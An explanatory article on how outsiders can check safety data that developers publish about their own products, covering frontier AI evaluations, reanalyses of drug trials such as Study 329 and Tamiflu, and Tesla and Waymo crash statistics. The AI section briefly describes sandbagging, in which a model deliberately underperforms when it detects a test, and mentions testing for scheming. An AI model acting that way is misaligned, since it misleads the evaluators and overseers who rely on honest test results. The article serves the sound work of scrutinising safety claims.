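# How outsiders can check the safety data that developers publish about their own systems

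## Why a developer's own safety data needs checking, and how it can be checked

Companies that make drugs, cars and artificial intelligence (AI) models test their own products for safety, and much of what the public knows about their dangers comes from these tests. The data include side effects in a clinical trial, crashes per million miles driven, and an AI model's score on a test of whether it could help someone build a weapon. The developer, meaning the company that built the product, usually designs the test, pays for it, keeps the records and writes the report. It also earns more when the results look good. A reviewer is a person or organization outside the developer that checks the data.

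In AI, company staff do most of this testing. The leading developers' safety frameworks have two stages. Developers first test whether a new model has reached a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which they have said they will act. If it has, they test whether their safeguards reduce the risk enough to go on. Internal teams typically carry out both stages, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from the Stanford University institute HAI, Kevin Klyman and his co-authors argued that without outside research, AI companies "grade their own homework". They wrote that developers vouched for their models based on internal red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, but released no evaluations that a government or an independent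 researcher could reproduce.

Even an honest company has to make many choices when it turns test records into a sentence in a press release, so checking its safety data does not presuppose fraud.

### From raw data to headline result

In this invented example, a developer wants to know whether its new model could do AI research unaided. It has promised extra safeguards once the model completes 20% of the tasks in a certain set. It gives the model five attempts at each of 40 tasks, which produces 200 transcripts. These transcripts, the full records of what the model did in each run, are the raw data. The headline result, the finding that the developer puts forward, is "The model completed 17% of tasks, below our threshold."

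Test results depend on choices made before the first run, including which version of the model to test. Developers save many snapshots of a model during training, and they train the later ones to refuse harmful requests. On a test of dangerous skills, a refusal looks the same as a failure, so a version with safety training can score low even though it still has the skill. For this reason, outside groups working on cybersecurity and biosafety have tested OpenAI's models both with and without the safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Results also depend on the prompts, the settings and the harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. The Frontier Model Forum warns that models can be surprisingly sensitive to minor variations in a prompt.

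The result also depends on how the runs are counted. The model completed its task in 34 of the 200 runs. In another 30, the harness crashed before the model could finish, and in six more, the model did the work correctly but saved the answer in the wrong format. If one success in five attempts counts as completing a task, the model completed 16 of the 40 tasks.

| Way of counting | Completed | Out of | Result |
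|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed runs count as failures | 34 | 200 runs | 17% |
| Crashed runs left out | 34 | 170 runs | 20% |
| Crashed runs left out, wrong format accepted | 40 | 170 runs | 23.5% |
| One success in five attempts is enough | 16 | 40 tasks | 40% |

Each row depends on an adjustment, a change made between the raw data and the headline result, and a competent analyst could defend any of them. For example, there is reason to leave out crashed runs, because a crash reveals nothing about the model's ability unless the model caused it. The last row matters if a thief needs to succeed only once. The developer in the example published the only row that falls below its threshold. Whether that was manipulation depends on why it chose that row, which readers can't tell from the 17% figure.

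The developer also chose a comparison. A score of 17% looks close to the threshold, but it would look like a large jump if the previous model had scored 4%, and harmless next to a human researcher who completes 80% of the tasks. Finally, the developer chose the wording. The data support the claim that one version of the model, with one harness, failed at most of these tasks. A developer may prefer to write that the model "cannot do AI research", which is a claim about every harness and every user. The Frontier Model Forum advises reviewers to look for claims that go beyond the data in this way, and for places where a lack of evidence is treated as proof that something is absent.

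### Which result counts as favourable

An AI developer can gain from a high score in its sales material and a low score in its safety report, sometimes on closely related skills, because buyers want a capable system while regulators and the public want one that stays below the danger threshold. Drug makers and carmakers seldom face this conflict over safety, since buyers, regulators and the public all want fewer side effects and fewer crashes.

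A sceptical reader should ask whether a high score on a coding benchmark reflects too much effort, such as many attempts, a special version of the model, or practice on the test questions, and whether a low score on a test of dangerous skills reflects too little. Drawing out everything a model can do takes time and skill, so a team that stops early gets a reassuringly low score without intending to. The design of the test can also favour the company, because a very hard test keeps every model under the threshold, including models that could already help an attacker with something simpler. The model itself may also lower the score by sandbagging, which OpenAI defines as deliberately underperforming when the model detects a test.

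### Why silence should give a seller away, and when it does not

Economists have an argument that none of this should worry a careful audience much. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but he cannot lie, because anyone can open the box after the sale. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, since with even three apples inside he would have done better to say "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should conclude that it holds exactly six. Since buyers assume the worst that is consistent with his words, the seller does best to state the true number.

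Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can withhold any of them but cannot falsify them. The model also applies to any other interested party that tries to sway a decision by choosing which data to show, such as a firm dealing with its regulator. In equilibrium, the decision-maker assumes that any withheld data is unfavorable, so the firm discloses everything relevant.

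If safety data worked like this, a reviewer would only need to verify what the developer volunteered, but the argument holds only if the audience can tell when something is missing. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested dropping this assumption by making the number of data points uncertain, but left that work to others.

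Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers sit on information whose release would not hurt their firm's future earnings. One answer, as Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, presents it to students at Stanford, is that a manager may simply have no information, and may have no way of proving it. Silence then has an innocent explanation, and managers with bad news can hide among those with none. The apples show how far this goes. Suppose that a fraction *p* of sellers never counted, that boxes hold any number from 0 to 100 with equal likelihood, and that *T* is what buyers will assume about a silent seller's box. Sellers with fewer than *T* apples stay silent, so *T* has to equal the average box among the silent:

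T = (p × 50 + (1 − p) × (T/100) × (T/2)) / (p + (1 − p) × (T/100))

If one seller in ten never counted, *T* is about 24. Every seller who counted fewer than 24 apples keeps quiet, and buyers assume his box holds about 24. If half the sellers never counted, *T* is about 41. Even a small doubt about whether evidence exists therefore lets everyone with a low count hide it.

When an AI developer publishes no result for a danger test, outsiders often can't tell whether it skipped the test, disliked the result, or had the test break down. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* examines the last possibility by modeling a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. When he knows the quality is low, he stays silent so that he looks like a seller whose test was inconclusive.

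Disclosure may also have a cost. In models that include one, which Smith traces to the early 1980s, a firm publishes only when the gain over silence exceeds the cost. AI developers have valid reasons to withhold information, because a detailed account of a weapons test can reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. Developers with worse reasons for silence can cite these instead.

Audiences don't always infer that undisclosed information is unfavourable, even when they could. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the receiving players were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of safety reports get little such feedback, since the harm may be rare or may not have happened yet.

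Even a fully rational audience loses information if its attention is limited. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only so many observations, and the salesman reports that many, choosing the most favourable he has. The buyer is not fooled, because he assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported, but he never learns how bad they are.

### Five tries and one reported pass

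How much selective reporting costs the reader is a matter of arithmetic. The figures in this example are again invented. Suppose a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, so the prior probability that it is safe is 50%. A safe system passes a certain test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. The developer runs the test once, having promised to publish whatever happens, and the system passes. By Bayes' rule the probability that the system is safe becomes

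0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 83%

(the two halves of the prior cancel out). Now let the developer try up to five times and publish only a pass. A safe system will almost certainly produce one. An unsafe system fails all five tries with probability 0.8⁵, about 33%, and so produces a publishable pass 67% of the time. The probability of safety after a published pass is

1.00 / (1.00 + 0.67) ≈ 60%

The developer can truthfully publish "the system passed" in both cases. A reader who assumes there was a single honest test will put the probability at 83%, when the evidence supports 60%. With ten tries allowed, the evidence supports only about 53%, barely above the reader's starting estimate.

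If the developer had reported all five tries, they would have been far more informative than one. Five passes would put the probability of safety above 99.9%, while one pass and four failures would put it below 0.01%. When a developer reports selectively, the reader cannot tell which of these results occurred.

The calculation assumes that each try is independent. That is a fairly good assumption for AI models, which often behave differently on the same prompt, and for clinical trials with new patients. It doesn't hold for a test that gives the same result every time. A developer can also get five tries by testing five variants of a model and publishing the best result. Meta's Llama 4 prompted a dispute over this practice in 2025.

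### The kinds of check

The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways an outside assessor can check a safety claim. In confirmation, the assessor examines whether the developer's staff carried out their own assessment properly and whether the conclusion follows. In robustness, the assessor tests the claim with methods the assessor chooses. (The Forum also lists "supplementation", in which outsiders provide expertise or extra staff, but this is more help with the work than a check on it.) A figure can pass one check and fail the other. For example, the 17% in the invented example might be correct but come from tasks that have little to do with AI research.

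The easiest way to check a report is to read it critically. A reader can ask what the denominator was, whether the threshold has moved since last year, and whether the test measures the danger or only something related to it. The Frontier Model Forum's examples include "capture the flag" hacking exercises, which may measure skill at puzzles, and questions about pathogens, which may measure general knowledge of microbiology. Critical reading can expose a bad argument but not a bug in the test software or an unreported run.

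Outsiders can check a developer's safety data more thoroughly when they have more documents. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tried to train it to be as dangerous as possible to see what a malicious user might achieve. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that test. OpenAI instead spent several weeks sharing its methods and test outputs with outside assessors, changed the procedure after their comments, and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations. This account comes from OpenAI itself, but readers can judge the reasons it gave.

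Reanalysis means computing a result again from the raw data. The Forum does not list it by name, but it belongs with confirmation. A reviewer with the 200 transcripts could reproduce every row of the table and would see that only one row falls below 20%. Reanalysis catches exclusions that favor the developer, altered scoring rules and arithmetic errors. It covers only the records that the developer hands over. If the developer had run an earlier batch of 200 with a different prompt, the second batch might contain no sign of it.

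In a replication, the reviewer produces new data by running the same test on the same system. This directly corrects for the developer's five tries. If an outsider repeats the test once and the system passes, the probability that it is safe rises from 60% to about 88%; if it fails, the probability falls below 9%. Replication also reveals mistakes in the original set-up and hidden bias in the scoring methods. The Frontier Model Forum recommends it especially for results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Exact replication is difficult because the reviewer needs a nearly identical version of the model and the original prompts and scoring rules.

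Chance also complicates replication when a result is close to a threshold. If the true rate is 17%, a measurement over 200 independent runs will typically differ from it by two or three points, so a rerun that gave 20% would not show that the developer's figure was wrong. And replication repeats any faults in the test's design.

Using a different test avoids those faults. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models work autonomously, has its own sets of tasks, and Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims. Other assessors try to break the safeguards directly. Agreement between independent methods is strong evidence. Disagreement can reveal a danger that the developer never thought to look for, but it can also mean that the tests measure different things, and the field has no technical standards for deciding which is the case. A different test also cannot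 show whether the developer calculated its own figure honestly. If testers fail to break a safeguard, that shows only that they could not do it in the time they had.

Outsiders who want to replicate a developer's tests or run their own mostly need the developer's consent. The Stanford HAI brief summarises an earlier paper, which reviewed the policies of seven large AI companies and found that none fully protected good-faith research, while their terms of service often forbade it. Reviewers who get early access accept conditions. OpenAI requires its written approval before they publish findings on unreleased models. It says this review is meant to protect confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. Still, if any developer used such a power to approve favourable reports and delay the others, readers would face the same problem as with the five tries,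 even though outsiders had run the tests.

Inspection inside the company is the only check that deals directly with missing evidence. A reviewer who can search the logs and question the staff can find out how many times the developer ran a test, which meets the condition on which Grossman's and Milgrom's argument depends. Inspection does not show whether the test was any good, and a reviewer can inspect only what the company recorded and kept. Inspection also requires the most from the developer. The Frontier Model Forum holds that assessors should receive the minimum information necessary, to protect training data and model weights (the numbers that make up the model). Rerunning one test requires little information, but establishing that no run went unreported requires the company's whole log of runs and some way of telling that the log is complete.

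## Drug trials: what outsiders found in the raw data

Outside reviewers have worked from company records longer in medicine than in any other field, because drug trials produce detailed records. At each visit, a doctor fills in a case report form with the patient's scores and doses, and describes any complaints in the doctor's own words. Company staff copy the forms into listings, give each complaint a standard code, and write a clinical study report that can run to thousands of pages. Most doctors read only the journal article, which is about ten pages long. Events can be left out or renamed at each step, and readers of the article can't see these changes.

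### The published result of Study 329

In 1994 SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, began Study 329, a trial of its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in adolescents. Doctors at 12 psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada enrolled 275 patients aged 12 to 18 who had been depressed for at least eight weeks. A computer-generated list assigned 93 of them to paroxetine, 95 to imipramine (an older antidepressant) and 87 to a placebo. For eight weeks neither the patients nor their doctors were supposed to know who was taking what.

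The company's protocol, the plan for the trial, named two primary outcomes, the measures used to judge whether the drug worked. Both used the Hamilton scale, on which a doctor rates depression from 0 to 52, with higher scores meaning worse depression. The outcomes were the average fall in score and the share of patients who responded, meaning that their score ended at 8 or below or fell by at least half.

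In the trial reported in *Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression* (2001), paroxetine did not outperform the placebo on either primary outcome. Keller, Ryan and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the drug was "generally well tolerated and effective", and Martin Keller's university announced the result under the headline *Paxil treats major depression in adolescents, study finds* (2001). The figures below all come from the 2001 paper. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug did nothing, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less.

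| Outcome after eight weeks | Paroxetine | Placebo | p-value | Status in the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Hamilton score | 8.24 | 9.88 | 0.13 | Primary |
| Score of 8 or below, or halved | 66.7% | 55.2% | 0.11 | Primary |
| Score of 8 or below | 63.3% | 46.0% | 0.02 | Absent |
| Doctor rates patient much or very much improved | 65.6% | 48.3% | 0.02 | Absent |
| Depressed mood, Hamilton scale | 0.99 | 1.53 | 0.001 | Absent |
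| Depressed mood, a second interview scale | 2.37 | 2.90 | 0.05 | Absent |

The abstract named the two primary outcomes but gave results only for the other four. The second and third rows of the table differ only in how they count eleven patients, eight on placebo and three on paroxetine, who had halved their scores without getting down to 8. The protocol counted them as successes, and counting them as failures lowers the p-value from 0.11 to 0.02. In one passage the paper described the significant result as "response (i.e., primary outcome measure)", although the protocol defined response more broadly.

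### The same figures, read by the protocol

In 2013 an international group of researchers started the Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials (RIAT) initiative. They asked companies to publish their unpublished trials and correct their misreported ones, and encouraged outsiders to do so if the companies would not. GSK did not offer to correct Study 329, and replied that the 2001 paper reflected its authors' "honestly-held views" and was not false or misleading.

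Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues then reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329* (2015). Their efficacy calculations matched the company's clinical study report, but they disagreed with the company about which calculations counted. The protocol allowed paroxetine to be compared with placebo alone only if a test across all three groups was significant. The company had skipped that overall test. When the reanalysts ran it, the p-values were 0.20 for the average fall in score and 0.27 for response. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference of 1.6 points, while the protocol had set 4 points as clinically meaningful.

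The reanalysts left out the four significant outcomes because they were not in the protocol or its amendments. According to GSK's study report, the outcomes were in an analysis plan written about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. If so, they could not have been chosen for their results. The reanalysts repeatedly asked GSK for the plan but never received it.

Keller, Birmaher and colleagues (2016) replied in a letter to the BMJ, which had published the reanalysis. They wrote that the academic authors, not the sponsor, had added the measures before unblinding, because specialists had come to doubt that the Hamilton scale worked well for young patients. They also pointed out that they had printed both primary results. Doubts about the Hamilton scale could plausibly explain some of the additions, but two of the four come from that scale. The company's study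 report also contains comparisons on 28 outcomes. If a useless drug had a 5% chance of appearing to work on each, and the outcomes were independent, it would appear to work on at least one 76% of the time. Depression measures overlap, so the true figure is lower, but the 2001 paper did not correct for multiple comparisons.

In *An international, multicenter, placebo-controlled trial of paroxetine in adolescents*, Berard (2006) reported a second trial and described the earlier evidence of efficacy as resting on secondary endpoints. The second trial again showed no significant difference from placebo on either primary outcome.

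### Counting suicidal events

The reanalysts' safety figures differed from the company's. The 2001 paper listed 265 adverse events on paroxetine and the clinical study report listed 338, but the reanalysts counted 481 from the listings in the study report. The most serious difference was in the number of patients with suicidal thoughts or self-harming behaviour.

| Count of patients | Paroxetine (93) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
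|---|---|---|---|
| Keller and colleagues, 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's clinical study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Le Noury and colleagues, 2015 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

Part of the difference came from the labels used for side effects. The company's coders used an in-house dictionary that put suicidal thoughts and gestures under "emotional lability", a phrase that suggests moodiness. The 2001 paper used that label in its table of side effects and explained what it covered only in a parenthesis elsewhere. The reanalysts recoded the doctors' original words with MedDRA, the dictionary that regulators now use, which has separate terms for suicidal thoughts and for self-harm.

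The way side effects were grouped also hid psychiatric harms. Keller and colleagues put psychiatric events under "nervous system" with headache and dizziness, which are common on any pill. They reported 115 nervous-system events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, less than twice as many. Without headache and dizziness, there were 61 on paroxetine and 15 on placebo, four times as many. They also listed only side effects that reached 5% of patients in a group, so a problem that coders split among agitation, nervousness and hostility could be missing from the list entirely.

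The reanalysts also counted harms over a longer period, which included the one to two and a half weeks when patients gradually came off the drug and, for some, a further 30 days of follow-up. One patient attempted suicide three days after stopping paroxetine. The company had filed that withdrawal under the trial's later, optional phase, and the reanalysts moved it back to the earlier phase.

Finally, they read 93 case report forms and found 23 adverse events on paroxetine that company staff had never copied into the listings, 12 of them psychiatric. For these patients, the listings had missed 14% of events on paroxetine and 13% on placebo, so copying errors alone would hardly have changed the comparison of total events, whereas codes, groups and dates changed it far more.

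The original paper also relied on the treating doctors' judgments about whether the drug had caused serious adverse events. Eleven paroxetine patients had such events, and the doctors blamed the drug for only one, a headache. The reanalysts found that some doctors had learned what a patient was taking before they made this judgment. One doctor, who knew that his patient was on placebo, recorded a suicidal event as "definitely related to treatment" because the placebo had not worked.

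The recount makes the gap harder to attribute to chance. By Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small counts, a gap at least as wide as 5 against 1 would arise by chance about one time in five, and one at least as wide as 11 against 2 about one time in fifty. Le Noury and colleagues refused to run such tests on harms, arguing that the trial was not designed to detect harms, and published all the events for readers to judge.

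Keller and colleagues objected to nearly all of this. They wrote that the MedDRA dictionary was not available when they did the study, and that the reanalysts had read a non-random third of the forms, stretched the counting period, interpreted "emotional lability" as suicidality, and known which patients took which drug. (Le Noury and colleagues state that they coded blind.) Keller's group also cited an analysis by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which found no significant rise in suicidality in Study 329 alone. But the FDA's range for that study ran from less than half the placebo risk to 33 times it, which rules out almost nothing, and across all trials of this class of drug in young people the FDA found about double the risk. The lack of MedDRA also doesn't explain why the 2001 paper gave five cases when the company's own report had seven.

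The reanalysts had interests of their own and made judgment calls. David Healy had served as an expert witness against GSK in lawsuits over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid Jon Jureidini for analysis in a class action over this trial. The team declared both facts. They also acknowledged that different decisions on three doubtful patients would change their count, and later conceded on Healy's blog that they were as subject to unwitting bias as anyone. Their best protection against the charge of bias was to deposit their data tables and code in a public repository, where a critic can recode every event. Keller and colleagues challenged the methods but did not publish a rival count in their reply.

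### A thousand hours through a periscope

GSK had already posted most of the clinical study report on its website. In 2004 the New York attorney general had sued the company for concealing problems with paroxetine in young people, and David Healy's blog records that GSK settled for $2.5 million and a promise to open its trial data. The public report was enough for the efficacy analysis, but to analyze harms the team needed the case report forms, which GSK released only after long correspondence and approving the team's analysis plan in December 2013.

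The forms came to about 77,000 pages, and GSK gave access through a remote desktop that displayed one page at a time. The reanalysts could not print, annotate or sort the pages, and in practice only one person could do the reading. At least 1,000 pages were missing. In one case, someone had inserted a sheet marking pages 114 to 223 as absent, without giving a reason. Examining a third of the forms took about 1,000 hours, or roughly 11 hours per patient. At that pace, one person would have needed about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work, to examine the forms for all 275 patients in this fairly small trial. The team had no specific grant for the work.

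GSK agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included promoting paroxetine unlawfully for adolescents and helping to prepare a misleading article about the trial. The journal did not attach a formal notice to the 2001 paper until September 2025, ten years after the reanalysis and weeks after a lawyer sued its owner and publisher, as Retraction Watch reported in *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The notice mentions concerns without describing them. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026, ruling that the lawyer had no standing, and the journal's review was still open then, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

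### Seventy-four trials in the regulator's files

One misreported trial could be an accident. To find out how common misreporting was, Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, and his colleagues needed a list from which no company had removed trials. The FDA has such a list because companies that want to market a drug in the United States have to tell the agency about their trials before they know the results. Agency statisticians then analyse the data by the outcome the company named in advance.

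In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Turner's team identified 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, in the FDA's files and searched for them in medical journals.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published with the same verdict | Published as positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

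Almost a third of the trials, 23 of 74, never appeared in a journal. A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have thought that 94% had succeeded, but the FDA judged that only 51% of all 74 had. The published effect of the drugs was on average 32% larger than the effect in the FDA's data, and the inflation for individual drugs ranged from 11% to 69%. All 12 drugs still beat placebo in the FDA's data.

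Turner's team needed only a complete list of trials and a consistent judgment of each one, not patient records. This was little enough work that the team could cover a whole class of drugs, but any fault in the data that companies gave to the FDA would carry over into the results. The team also could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing papers or journals had rejected them.

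### The dispute over Tamiflu

Governments stockpiled the flu drug oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, because they believed it would keep people out of hospital in a pandemic. Britain spent about £424 million on it. Much of the evidence came from a 2003 article that pooled ten trials sponsored by Roche. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had relied on the article in its own review. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, wrote to Cochrane and pointed out that only two of the ten trials had appeared in journals.

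The Cochrane reviewers asked Roche for the data. Roche first offered it under a confidentiality agreement, which the reviewers declined to sign, and later sent partial reports. The reviewers kept asking, published their correspondence with the company, and obtained some documents from the European regulator. Roche agreed to hand over the full study reports in 2013, about four years after the first request. By then the reviewers had decided to work only from study reports instead of journal articles.

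The 2014 Cochrane review found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms in adults by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, but found no reduction in hospital admissions. Tamiflu reduced pneumonia only in cases that trial staff had recorded without confirming the diagnosis. It caused nausea in about one extra patient in 28 and vomiting in about one in 22.

Other analysts then used the same company's trials and reached a different answer. In 2015 Joanna Dobson, Stuart Pocock and two co-authors reported in the *Lancet* that 0.6% of Tamiflu patients had gone into hospital, against 1.7% on placebo. A group that received money from Roche funded the work. The two analyses disagreed, however, because they counted different patients. Dobson's team counted only patients whose laboratory tests had shown influenza, arguing that the drug cannot help anyone else. The Cochrane reviewers counted everyone in the trials,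 because doctors usually prescribe on symptoms and because they suspected that the drug affects the antibody test and so distorts who counts as infected. Either choice is defensible, and people could see that a choice had been made only because they had access to the records. In 2023 a further review, in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, pooled 15 trials and found no significant reduction in hospital admissions even among infected outpatients, which favours the Cochrane reading.

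### What registration and data sharing have achieved

Since 2005 the leading medical journals have refused to publish trials whose sponsors had not entered them in a public register before enrolling patients. A 2007 US law also requires the results of many trials to be posted within a year of completion. A register shows anyone which trials exist and which outcomes their sponsors promised to measure, which is part of what Turner had to get from the FDA's files.

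Turner's team repeated its study in 2022 with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported nearly half of the negative and doubtful trials, up from around one in ten among the older drugs, but the rest were still unpublished or presented as positive. The published results overstated the drugs' effect by roughly half as much as they had for the older drugs. Registration may not explain all of the improvement, because other things changed over the same years.

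Enforcement has been weak. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues at Oxford checked 4,209 trials that fell under the American reporting duty and found in 2020 that sponsors had posted results on time for 41% and at any point for 64%. Companies complied more often than universities. The FDA could fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not yet fined any. Researchers can also depart from their registered outcomes unnoticed unless someone compares them with the published article. When Ben Goldacre's group at Oxford did so for 67 trials in five leading journals, they found that authors had added an average of more than five undeclared outcomes per trial. The group sent correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

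Access to patient records has advanced least. Journals have required a data-sharing statement in trial reports since 2018, but authors can comply by stating that they will not share their data. In 2021, Valentin Danchev and colleagues examined trials in three leading journals and found 89 whose authors had said they would put patient data in a repository. Only 17 had done so, partly because of embargoes.

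Researchers who get patient-level data are still finding what the Study 329 team found. Xu, Kim and colleagues (2025) reanalysed part of the most influential trial of what to try when a first antidepressant fails, in *Restoring STAR*D*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They wrote that the major publications from that trial had departed from its planned analysis. An earlier reanalysis put the share of patients who recovered over up to four or five treatments at 35%, compared with the 67% the original investigators reported. The investigators have defended their figure in print.

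## Waymo and Tesla: comparing crash rates fairly

Nobody randomly assigns trips to automated cars or human drivers, the way drug trials assign patients to a drug or a placebo, so the two groups can differ from the start. A company that claims its automated car is safer than a human driver has to take the human crash rate from police files, insurance records or its own customers, and the people in those records drove other cars on other roads. Analysts have to adjust for these differences, and the adjustments can change the result a great deal.

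Tesla and Waymo both report far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers have, but outsiders can check much more of Waymo's claim than of Tesla's. Tesla sells cars with driver assistance, known as Level 2 automation, which steers and brakes while the owner watches the road and stays ready to take over. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel.

### Why crashes per mile mislead

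In this invented example, owners of an assisted car drive 100 million miles with the system on, and ordinary drivers cover the same distance without it.

| | Motorway miles | Motorway crashes | City miles | City crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drivers | 30 million | 15 | 70 million | 140 | 1.55 |
| Assisted car | 90 million | 54 | 10 million | 24 | 0.78 |

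On motorways the assisted car crashes 0.6 times per million miles against 0.5 for ordinary drivers, and in cities 2.4 times against 2.0, so it is 20% worse on both. It seems twice as safe overall only because its owners use the system mostly on motorways, where everyone crashes less. To compare fairly, an analyst calculates how many crashes ordinary drivers would have had on the assisted car's mix of roads. They would have had 45 on motorways and 20 in cities, or 65 in all, and the assisted car had 78.

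Other differences distort the comparison in the same way. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where its taxis work, and 2.03 in Phoenix, so a taxi firm could cut its injury crash rate by more than two-thirds just by moving from San Francisco to Phoenix. Young drivers crash more often than middle-aged ones, and few of them buy expensive new cars. Older cars lack safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

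Crash counts for driverless cars also include more minor crashes than counts for human drivers. A driverless car's sensors record every scrape, whereas the police usually file a report only if there is enough damage. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, estimates that the police never hear of 60% of crashes that damage only property and 32% of crashes that injure someone. Comparing every contact by a driverless car with police records of human crashes would therefore be unfair to the driverless car.

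### What Tesla publishes

Since 2018 Tesla has issued quarterly reports on how many miles its cars travel between crashes, with and without its Autopilot system. For the third quarter of 2025 it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. Tesla counts a crash when an airbag or other active restraint goes off, whoever caused it. Tesla said in an earlier report, covered in InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Crash Data Shows Little To No Improvement For 2023*, that more than 35% of Autopilot crashes happen when another vehicle hits the Tesla from behind.

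Goodall (2023) points out in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* that drivers used Autopilot almost exclusively on freeways until November 2022. Tesla's comparison therefore had the same flaw as the motorway example. In the company's figures for the first eleven quarters, Teslas on Autopilot averaged 27.6 crashes per 100 million miles. Teslas driven manually with features such as emergency braking switched on averaged 48.7, so the Autopilot rate was 43% lower.

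Noah Goodall, a road-safety researcher, tested that gap in a separate study published in 2024. Tesla had not published how many miles its cars drove on each kind of road, so he estimated the effect of road type partly from naturalistic driving studies, in which researchers record volunteers' everyday trips. After this adjustment, Autopilot's advantage shrank from 43% to about 10%. When he also adjusted for driver age, Autopilot had about 11% more crashes than the comparison group. The study shows that road type and driver age could account for the whole advantage Tesla reported, but it relies too heavily on data from other sources to establish that Autopilot is more dangerous than an unaided driver.

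In January 2023 Tesla revised its past reports, explaining in a footnote that it had found crashes in which no restraint had deployed, crashes it had counted more than once, and invalid mileage records. These were good reasons for a correction, and the average Autopilot rate fell by only 3.6%. But Tesla also merged its two categories of driving without Autopilot, with and without active safety features. The combined rate should lie between the two original rates. Goodall found that it was higher than both in eight of the eleven quarters, probably because Tesla had reclassified some crashes. In the other three quarters, the figures made sense only if drivers had covered at least 86% of their miles without the safety features. That seems unlikely, because emergency braking comes on by default at the start of every drive, and researchers who inspected cars of several makes at service departments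 in 2016 found 93% of front-crash prevention systems switched on.

Merging the categories of cars with and without active safety features made Autopilot look better. For the same eleven quarters, its advantage was 43% against cars with the features and 62% against the merged category. Some increase is legitimate because the merged category includes cars without the features. Goodall considered whether Tesla had used an unusual definition of "with active safety features" or had left out some crashes, but concluded that he could not tell from the published data. He could make the comparison only because his separate study and the Internet Archive had recorded the old figures, which Tesla had removed from its website.

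Tesla changed its method again in November 2025, when it published separate data on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a more capable system that also works on city streets. It now separates highway driving from other driving, which answers part of the old criticism. According to Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet*, Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was active within five seconds before impact, so a crash can still count if the system switches off at the last moment. The Verge reported Tesla's main figures as one major collision per 5.1 million miles with FSD and one per 699,000 miles for the average American driver. In early 2026 Tesla put the FSD total at 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

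To estimate how far the average driver travels between crashes, Tesla divides the miles that all US vehicles travel by the number of vehicles in crashes after which at least one passenger car needed towing. A car can need towing even if no airbag went off, so the human count includes milder crashes than Tesla's own, which favours Tesla. Tesla does not correct for unreported human crashes, which works against it, but probably not by much, because crashes that require towing rarely go unreported. Federal data do not split these crashes into highway and non-highway, so Tesla uses the split among its own customers when they drive without FSD. It does not adjust for the age of the average American car or driver.

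Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions could raise or lower the average, and argues that the comparison with manually driven Teslas is the most direct one. That comparison removes differences between cars and recording equipment, but owners still choose when to use FSD, and they may drive themselves in heavy rain or at a confusing junction. A low crash rate with FSD also reflects the human supervising it, so it doesn't measure how safely the car would drive alone. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman called the report marketing and concluded that none of its claims held up once he read the fine print. The Verge quoted another critic who had "very little faith" in the numbers because of Tesla's past conduct.

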